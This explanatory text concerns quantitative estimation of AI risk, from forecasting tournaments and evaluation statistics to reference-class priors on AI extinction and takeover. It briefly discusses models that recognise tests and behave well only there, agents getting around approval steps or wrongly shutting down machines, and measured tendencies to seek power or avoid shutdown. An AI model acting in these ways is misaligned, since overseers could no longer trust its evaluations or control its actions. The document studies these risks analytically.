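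### Missed benchmarks

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group of forecasters had given to AI achievements that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
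| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. Assuming no change worked well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but it would have been badly wrong for the AI benchmarks.

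A forecaster who gave a 2.3% chance to something that then happened may just have been unlucky. Bad luck seems less likely to explain four such surprises, but they are not four separate tests, because faster progress in language models could have produced them all. If the four were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. For the Olympiad result alone, the ratio is less than four. Either figure favours the experts' view of the pace of AI, and is evidence against relying on whatever past cases led the superforecasters to expect slower progress.

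Superforecasters have since changed their view of how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

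Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Both groups expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes by 8 May, before the survey had closed.

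### From capabilities to extinction

A forecaster who was wrong about benchmarks should change an extinction estimate only to the extent that it depended on the pace of progress. As an invented example, suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave fast progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of extinction at 2% if progress was fast and 0.2% if it was slow. The total risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%, the same as the tournament's median. Once it is clear that progress is fast, the estimate should rise to 2%, which is about five times as high but still below the experts' 3%. Another superforecaster, who thought the risk was 0.38% at any speed, would have no reason to change it.

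The 2023 sceptics resembled both of these people. They already expected powerful AI within the century, and their doubts that AI would have dangerous goals or could easily kill everyone have little to do with scores on a mathematics test. But they also thought AI would take centuries to displace humans, and they placed much of the risk after 2100. If AI displaces humans sooner, some of that risk moves into this century, and society has less time to prepare.

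The institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most and least accurate forecasters were about equally worried about AI, so the tournament data don't show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

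## Estimating specific AI failures from related evidence

A forecaster estimating the probability of extinction has to judge a long chain of events at once. Researchers who study more specific AI failures usually split the chain into steps. The hospital can do the same by estimating the chance of a dangerous overstep separately from the chance that it leads to severe harm.

### What each record stands in for

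*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sorts the evidence on new AI risks into test results, historical records and expert judgement. For the agent, it helps to divide the historical records further.

| Evidence | What it records | What it stands in for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | The new model on artificial tasks | The new model at work | Test tasks differ from real jobs |
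| Incident records | Failures of AI systems already in use | Failures of the new agent | Patchy reporting, and no count of jobs that went well |
| Earlier models | Predecessors on the same tests or jobs | The new model's tendency to overstep | Abilities and permissions have changed |
| Other industries | Accidents involving people or machines | What follows an overstep | Different causes |

The workshop participants thought that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, shows whether an ability exists but gives little evidence of how often anyone will use it or what harm would follow. They also worried that models may recognise tests and that developers may game the tests. Incident reports often omit which tools or abilities were involved, and public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part.

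Comparisons with a world without AI are also getting harder to make. Once most attackers use AI, nobody can record how often unaided attacks succeed, much as the NHS records on larotrectinib could not show how patients would have fared without the drug.

### Pooling test results

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has applied partial pooling to test results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, point out that a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so testers may have fewer than 20 results per test. The results also come in layers, with repeated attempts at each question and many questions in each subject. In simplified form, their model for the number of correct answers in subject *j* is

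correct*ⱼ* ~ Binomial(*nⱼ*, *pⱼ*)

ln(*pⱼ*/(1 − *pⱼ*)) = θ*ⱼ*, with θ*ⱼ* ~ N(μ, τ²).

This is the normal hierarchical model again, on a scale that keeps every success rate between 0 and 1. In the worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Averaging over all the questions gives 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance falls midway between the two subjects because it gives them roughly equal weight, which is also why NICE's assessors got a lower response rate for larotrectinib than Bayer did. Neither figure would suit a company that wants Claude only for coding, since both are well above its coding score.

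With only two subjects, the method's estimate of τ depends heavily on its prior, which in the example puts τ at around 0.1, although the two subjects are about 1.8 apart on the same scale. The 8,000 answers outweigh the prior for these two, but the predicted range for a third subject would probably be much too narrow.

The rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies wholly inside the wider one. The hospital's agent, with no failures in 20 runs, has an interval from zero to about 13%. Its predecessor, with 6 failures in 200 runs, has an interval from about 1% to 6%. Under this rule the two agents count as equally safe, but only because the new one has had too few runs to reveal a difference.

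The case for pooling is stronger for estimation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on several benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of the benefit of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from a method that resamples whole groups of results. The paper also notes that AI testers still rarely use hierarchical models.

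### Bands in place of failure rates

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident using probabilistic risk assessment. They diagram the plant's parts, find out how often each part fails, and work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this method doesn't carry over directly to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with each release or round of training, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed.

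They therefore ask assessors to place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, with bands as wide as a factor of ten. The likelihood levels come from structured judgement, since there are no failure counts to supply them. Assessors break a scenario into parts, compare each part with reference examples, take account of tests and of any experience with comparable systems, and write down their assumptions. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the framework suggests this formula for misuse:

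P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

When the evidence is this thin, a range is better than an exact figure, which would hide the uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, and the errors are independent, the 95% range for their product spans a factor of almost 90. But a range of 1% to 10% a year is little help to a hospital that will accept a risk of up to 2%, because the true risk could be above or below that limit.

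### A ransomware attack in steps

Murray and colleagues try to get closer to a number. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks, where

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The researchers first choose a scenario and break it into steps. They use historical rates and case studies to estimate each quantity as it would be without AI, then choose benchmarks relevant to it. Experts link the benchmarks to the quantities. For each of about five benchmark tasks, the experts imagine an AI that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely a criminal group with access to it would be to complete the step. A computer simulation then combines the answers, drawing values at random from each expert's ranges.

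In one scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small firm's network, steals its files and encrypts them for ransom. The estimates below are for attackers without AI and come from a check on the review process. The researchers replaced three of the scenario's twelve probabilities with false ones and warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

| Step | Original estimate | Range | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
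|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 85% | Too high, perhaps 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 90% | "A little high" |
| Collect valuable files | 90% | 75–95% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three planted errors, which Murray and colleagues count as a success. It is a modest success, because the reviewer was looking for errors and still commented only mildly on one of 20 percentage points. The reviewer would probably miss smaller, unintentional mistakes. The researchers also marked the source material for all three original estimates as weak. Multiplying those estimates gives a 32% chance of completing these three steps, but multiplying the low ends of their ranges gives 4%, and multiplying the high ends gives 77%.

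Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an AI gives the attacker a 70% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 2.8% of the time. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, giving the attacker a 90% chance at every step, or weak, giving a 50% chance. The average for each step is still 70%, but the attack succeeds 17% of the time. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of dependence is likely, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling it is laborious, since ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be correlated.

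Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. This would solve the problem if experts adjusted their estimates enough. In the invented example, an expert would have to answer 70% for the first step, 76% for the second and almost 90% for the tenth.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives results for nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario. For the rest, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one person checked for implausible answers. In the scenario that both estimated, the language models gave lower figures than the human experts for quantities such as the number of attackers, and narrower ranges. Neither of the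 study's two benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, though several scenarios depend on it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Failures that nobody has listed

All these methods need a list of things that could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios to move events from the third group into the second. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely and how costly each scenario is.

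Their model comes from insurance. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and *Zᵢ* is the loss from the *i*th, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*).

The expected loss per year is the number of catastrophes expected in a year times the average loss from each. An analyst who counts only catastrophes that have happened will underestimate how many to expect. Suppose the hospital puts the annual risk of failures like those on record at 0.5%. A scenario writer then thinks of the agent that slowly corrupts backups, and an underwriter puts the annual risk of that at 0.3%. The total rises to 0.8%, although no new incident has occurred.

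As a precedent, Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb in central Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium across the city, and the insurers calculate their losses down to the medical bills of workers in the area. But they assume, as instructed, that the bomb has gone off. The exercise is therefore good evidence that underwriters can estimate the losses from an event that has never happened, but not that they can estimate its likelihood. Adding detail to a scenario also tends to make it seem more probable, although each detail makes it less probable. The proposal keeps the people who write the scenarios independent of the underwriters, which should help.

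Historical precedents can also make a scenario concrete. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sets out to trace six risks from hazard to harm, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden or gradual loss of control, and to match each with a historical precedent, noting where the two differ. A single precedent can show how harm spreads, but it isn't enough to estimate how often that harm occurs. Chin also describes each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from an AI's competence or its incompetence. These dimensions would be useful for comparing the agent with a human insider, since a saboteur intends the damage and a careless administrator doesn't.

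### From frequent small events to rare large ones

Astronomers estimate the danger from large asteroids partly by counting small ones. A rock about 4 metres across enters the atmosphere roughly once a year. Among small asteroids, a tenfold increase in diameter makes impacts about 500 times rarer, so a 40-metre object should arrive about once in 500 years. The method works because a single process, collisions that break asteroids into smaller ones, produces many sizes in fairly regular proportions, and because those proportions hardly change over a human lifetime.

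Even so, the rule doesn't hold at every size. It would give one impact by a 1-kilometre asteroid in about 3 million years, but the usual estimate is one in about 500,000 years. Astronomers know this because they can count large asteroids through telescopes before they hit, whereas nobody can count severe AI failures before they happen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried a similar extrapolation on AI models. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who make billions. In the test, no request may produce the forbidden behaviour. But each has some probability of producing it, which testers can measure by asking many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. The method looks at how this probability rises among the most dangerous requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the level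 that one request in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The values of −ln *Q* are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.75. At that rate, the most dangerous request in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

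The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings for this task, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. The researchers also had some success in forecasting how often models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, though only in multiple-choice questions.

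This is the most direct evidence that anyone can forecast a rare AI behaviour before seeing it. The forecasts depend on test requests coming from the same source as real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their requests. They also did not extrapolate more than a thousandfold. Measuring the probabilities would require much more computation for an agent that takes hundreds of actions on each job.

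The method forecasts how often a behaviour occurs, but the hospital also needs to know how bad the result could be. Suppose a group of hospitals records 100 incidents a year in which an agent wrongly shuts down at least one machine, 10 with at least ten machines, and one with at least 100. The number of incidents falls in proportion to the number of machines, so extending the pattern gives one incident a century with at least 10,000. If it fell in proportion to the number of machines raised to the power 0.8, the estimate would be one every 16 years. With a power of 1.2, it would be one every 630 years or so.

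There is also less reason to expect a regular pattern than for asteroids. In one hospital, the agent's permissions may stop at 100 machines, so larger incidents cannot happen, while in another it may delete the one server that every other machine needs for logging in. The small incidents would look the same in both hospitals.

### The agent and its predecessors

The hospital can now try to estimate its own risk from earlier generations of the agent. In this invented example, four predecessors took the same large test and acted destructively in 6%, 4%, 1.5% and 1% of runs. The new agent's 20 clean runs are too few to add much to the estimate.

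**Capabilities change.** If we treat the four rates as exchangeable, the central prediction for the new agent is 2.4%, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.13% to 48%. But the rates are clearly falling, and we know the order of the generations in advance. When we include generation as a covariate, each rate is about 53% of the one before, and the prediction for the new agent drops to 0.5%, with an interval from 0.15% to 1.7%.

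A covariate fixes this problem if the trend continues, but it doesn't account for people giving better agents more work. If the failure rate per job falls to 53% of its earlier level and the hospital hands over three times as many jobs, the number of failures rises by about 60%. The hospital can allow for that by multiplying the rate by the number of jobs it plans. A new ability, such as finding a way around an approval step, is harder to allow for if no earlier agent had it.

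**Tests differ from real work.** Suppose three of the predecessors also have good data from real use, and each overstepped about 200 times less often there than in the test. Applying the same ratio to the new agent gives 0.5%/200, or one overstep in 40,000 jobs. A covariate for the setting can make this correction, but only because some models have records in both settings. The correction fails if the new agent is better than its predecessors at recognising tests and behaves well only in them. Unreported incidents would also distort the ratio, so if hospitals noticed only half the oversteps, the true rate would be twice the estimate.

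For the remaining step, the chance that an overstep causes severe harm, the hospital uses its record of administrators' mistakes.

| Quantity | Source | Estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversteps per test run | Earlier generations | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| Real rate as a share of test rate | Models with both records | 1/200 | 5 |
| Jobs per year | The hospital's plans | 20,000 | – |
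| Severe harm per overstep | Administrators' mistakes | 1/200 | 10 |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.5 oversteps a year and a 0.25% annual risk of severe harm. If the three factors in the last column are 95% ranges and the errors are independent, the range for the result is 0.012% to 5.4%. The average over that range is about 0.85%, which is the figure to compare with the hospital's 2% limit. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the last row, so rehearsing the loss of a server would improve the estimate more than another round of tests on the agent.

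**Copies can fail together.** The 0.25% is the yearly risk from one agent. Suppose the group runs a copy at each of 30 hospitals. If the copies fail independently, there is a 7% chance each year that at least one causes severe harm, and almost no chance that many do. If every severe failure comes from a flaw that all the copies share, and it affects them all at the same time, the chance of any failure is only 0.25%, but a failure hits all 30 hospitals. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but simultaneous failures are worse for patients because ambulances can't be sent to the next hospital if its network is down too.

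Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the outcomes of any two copies in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then *m* copies running for a year are worth about

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent system-years. With ρ = 0.5, the 30 copies are worth 1.9, and no number of copies could be worth more than 2. Running them for five years without a failure would appear to give the 150 system-years needed to rule out a 2% risk. In fact, the record would be worth about 10, even if each year counts as a fresh test, and would rule out only risks above 26%.

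Adding a covariate can't fix this, because a covariate changes the predicted rate, and the problem is that failures come in groups. The solution is to add another level to the model, with a random effect that all copies of a version share. Estimating the size of that effect requires records from many versions, and the hospital has records from only four. Murray and colleagues mention a similar method, which is to include a common cause in the diagram of an attack. They suggest that the most important common cause may be tests that fail to reveal what an AI model can do, which would make every scenario look too safe at once.

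### Checking the estimates

Jackson and colleagues regard validating risk models as one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened. The workshop participants also thought many current estimates are best read as lower bounds, since they cover only the scenarios the modelers chose. They did not settle how detailed a model should be, because adding steps makes it more realistic but requires more numbers that nobody can estimate well.

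They were more hopeful about using several models at once. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage, yet the same safeguard may reduce it most in both. In the hospital's calculation, the chance of harm per overstep could be ten times too low, but requiring approval before each deletion would still cut the risk by the same proportion.

Single steps are also easier to check than whole scenarios. Researchers already run trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without an AI model, and Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with what a risk model predicted. The hospital could also compare its predictions with what happens in its first months. If it expects 10 blocked attempts to delete the wrong thing and its staff block 40, the ratio it assumed between tests and real work is probably wrong, and it should raise its estimate of severe harm without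 waiting for any to occur.

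## Priors on AI catastrophe built from reference classes

The hospital can correct its estimate as small incidents come in. Anyone estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity gets no such feedback, so the choice of past cases matters more. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) compiled what he believed was the first collection of reference classes for this question. He calls it a rough exercise and wants readers to adjust its results.

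### Six classes of past case

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction and the extent of "takeover", meaning the share of the resources otherwise available to people that superhuman AI would control. Takeover could leave everyone alive, and even better off. The table gives his figures for extinction over 50 years. The geometric mean gives very low figures more influence than an ordinary average does.

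| Reference class | What he counts | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Animals that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier inventions | Technologies that might have seemed deadly | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
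| Current AI systems | Deaths in a database of AI incidents | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | Recalls and withdrawals of cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

The sixth class, states and corporations, is relevant only to the risk of takeover. Freitas-Groff included it because an organisation of many people is arguably more intelligent than any one of its members.

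He gave the most weight to species, then to known threats, and far less to the other classes. He estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Averaging the same figures in two different ways gives a mean of about 0.03% or about 4%. The range for takeover is 5% to 60%.

### Humans, apes or all primates

About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. If AI affects humans as humans affected megafauna, the risk is 50%. But Freitas-Groff wanted a rate for intelligent species in general, and he knows of no other ape that has driven a species to extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He includes all three figures in his average. Two thirds of megafauna genera (groups of related species) disappeared, and dividing that share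 by the four genera of great ape gives 16.8%, which is close to the top of his overall range, 1 in 6.

Freitas-Groff supports dividing by quoting Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never had the fate of mice in their hands. Greater intelligence has usually not been enough to endanger other species. However, averaging over primates treats them as exchangeable, and an AI that outperforms people should not be treated as a random draw from them. Freitas-Groff concedes that if only the most intelligent species did this much damage, something even more intelligent could do more.

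Megafauna extinction rates also varied with how suddenly humans arrived. In the Americas and Australia, where the arrival was sudden, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI might become powerful very quickly. On this evidence, someone who expects AI to become powerful gradually should start from a lower prior than someone who expects a sudden rise.

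He expects the figures for known threats to be too low for AI, because an AI with a goal could look for survivors, which an asteroid can't do. The figures could also be too high, because scientists have shown how an asteroid could kill everyone but haven't shown the same for AI.

The takeover figures are harder to interpret. People use about half the world's land, US government spending equals 44% of GDP, and 99.9% of people are citizens of a state. These figures are shares, and a state that spends 44% of GDP spends much of it on the people it taxes. Freitas-Groff was surprised that the takeover figures were so much higher than the extinction figures. Part of the gap is probably due to his broad definition of control.

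### Counting the inventions that might have killed everyone

Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from a threatening invention using the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions without an extinction. Readers can work backwards from his published figures to find how many inventions he counted.

| Way of counting | Inventions implied | Risk with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Risk with a uniform prior |
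|---|---|---|---|
| Every invention that could have seemed deadly | 81 | 0.5/82 = 0.61% | 1.2% |
| Distinct categories of such inventions | 9 | 0.5/10 = 5.0% | 9.1% |
| An estimate from today's emerging technologies | 6.9 | 0.5/7.9 = 6.3% | 11% |

The last count isn't a whole number because he estimated it instead of going through history. He worked out what share of today's emerging technologies have a plausible claim to threaten extinction, then applied that share to the past.

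These figures depend on how finely an analyst divides the history of technology and on the prior, and they use no information about AI. Counting gunpowder, dynamite and the hydrogen bomb as three inventions gives a lower estimate than counting them as one category, explosives. An analyst with a prior of Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has a mean of 1%, would get 0.012% from the same 81 inventions.

This default prior is as implausible here as it was for the hospital's agent. Someone who held it before the first of the 81 inventions would have given humanity only a 6% chance of surviving them all. Freitas-Groff accepts that the estimates start from an even chance of extinction and ignore other evidence, such as how long humans have existed. He thinks the estimates should perhaps be treated as upper bounds.

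### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root for *n* estimates, and converts the result back to a probability. For the three versions of the megafauna figure (50%, 6.25% and 0.11%), the arithmetic mean is 18.8% and the geometric mean is 4.0%. Adding a fourth estimate of one in a billion lowers the arithmetic mean only to 14.1%, but cuts the geometric mean to 0.05%.

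One threat in Freitas-Groff's table, the collapse of the vacuum of space, has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ a year. With equal weights, that entry alone would pull the geometric mean of all 16 threats below 10⁻⁴⁰. His summary gives the lowest value as zero, and he replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure before taking geometric means.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that the order of averaging and updating doesn't matter, because new evidence that doubles the odds under every reference class also doubles their geometric mean. It also suits noisy measurements of one quantity that are each wrong by some factor. But the reference classes are closer to rival hypotheses about what AI resembles. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the megafauna are the right comparison, with a risk of 50%, and a 90% chance that asteroids are, with a risk of almost nothing. The total risk is then the weighted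 arithmetic mean, about 5%, and it cannot fall below 5% however small the asteroid risk is.

The arithmetic mean is therefore the better choice here, though it depends heavily on the weight given to the most alarming class. Across all his classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%.

Some of the published averages look impossible. For current AI systems, the geometric mean (0.139%) is higher than both the stated maximum (0.104%) and the arithmetic mean. According to the full document, Freitas-Groff fitted several distributions to the deaths in the incident database and extrapolated each to eight billion deaths. Nine of his 12 annual estimates were zero. The other three came from the Pareto distribution, which allows for extremely large events, and the highest was 0.0104% a year. That is about 0.52% over 50 years, but the summary repeats the ten-year maximum.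 The geometric mean exceeds the arithmetic mean because he replaced the nine zeros only when calculating the former. He warns that none of the distributions fits the data, so the estimate depends on which poorly fitting distribution is used.

There are two more errors. The average for AI's future share of the economy is 30.5%, below its stated minimum of 34.3%. The species section gives means of 8.24% and 0.907%, but the summary gives 6.69% and 0.524%. These discrepancies are small compared with the hundredfold gap between the two overall averages.

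### What survivors can learn from surviving

The estimate from inventions relies on a record with no extinctions in it, but nobody would have survived to record one. If this made the record worthless, the estimate would return from 0.61% to the prior of 50%. The same doubt applies to any estimate of natural risks based on the past. As ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened, so there is little other evidence to use.

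Tegmark and Bostrom argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that our survival so far does not by itself show that doomsday catastrophes are rare, since every observer belongs to a species that has survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy them. They used a simple model that also appears in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption and five survive one. Only five of the 55 surviving planets, or 9%, have an eruption on record, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors see.

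Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose a civilization has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a rate of 1 in 11. Among civilizations that survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is only 0.14% at the higher rate, compared with 39% at the lower one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to one, and the two pieces of evidence together favour it by about 72 to one.

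The general result follows from the likelihood. If each eruption has probability *p* and life survives it with probability *q*, then the probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

*p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*.

The last factor is the same for every value of *p*, so it cannot change which value fits best. The best estimate is still *k*/*n*, as it would be for a coin.

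Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have seen life on Earth end, but both have the same record of eruptions and survival, so Thomas sees no reason for them to draw different conclusions about the volcano. Selection does mislead in some cases, such as a study of centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their survival is no evidence about the diet if the researcher went looking for centenarians, but it would be good evidence if the researcher had picked the same people at random in their youth.

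Thomas acknowledges that the conclusion depends on a disputed philosophical question: whether people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Without a strong reason to give up that ordinary rule, Thomas has the better argument, and a clean record is evidence of low risk even for people who could not have seen any other kind of record.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much selection could matter. If the annual risk of natural extinction is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be only about 10%, so they concluded that the true risk is probably lower. They then supposed that early humans could not study their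 own past until some chance development, such as language. This weakened the bounds by less than a factor of two, because survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed early and so would see a short history.

The bias becomes severe only if becoming an observer takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible. Thomas replies that even then the long wait would be evidence of safety, because humanity had to survive it.

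Neither side's argument makes the record reassuring about AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bound offers no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, and humanity has not yet lived alongside superhuman AI.

### Dating the arrival of AGI

Freitas-Groff presents his figures as the risk by 2070, but most of them describe the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives. The risk by a fixed date also depends on when it arrives. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, used reference classes to estimate when AGI might arrive. It defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

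He asked what someone should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into it each year and that it had not yet produced AGI. Laplace's rule treats the 64 years to 2020 as 64 failed trials. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Davidson replaced that 50% with a lower figure, 1/*X*. In his basic model, the chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* failed years, is

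*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%, if *X* = 300, 8.9% if *X* = 100, and 1.5% if *X* = 1,000. He used four reference classes to choose *X*.

| Reference class | First-year probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
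| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson chose these classes because he could get a usable figure from each, not because they were the most relevant, and he calls all four arguments fairly weak. He also tried measuring trials in researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so more trials would fit in before 2036, and the central estimate rose to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. Combining the versions gave him 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

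A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explanation of the model, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson's report answers that the trials need not be real, because they are a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, and other ways give similar results. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it leaves the choice of *X* to judgement, and *X* affects the result more than any other input.

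It is too early to score Davidson's forecast for 2036, but as of late 2026 his figures look much too low. In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which is four times his central estimate and more than twice the top of his range. Their survey used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than his, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In the basic model with *X* = 300, by contrast, six more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. The person in isolation never hears what AI has achieved since 2020, but Davidson intended his result as a prior to be updated on such evidence. Anyone who kept using it as a forecast would have become more confident that AGI was far off while AI was advancing quickly.

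### Which choices drive the range

The next table compares the choices in Freitas-Groff's exercise by how much they change a figure.

| Choice | Changes the figure by a factor of |
|---|---|
| New species or known threats as the reference class | About 1,200 |
| Humans alone or the average primate | 450 |
| Arithmetic or geometric mean of all the classes | About 120 |
| Many independent AI systems or a single one | 10 to 100 |
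| Seven threatening inventions or 81 | About 10 |
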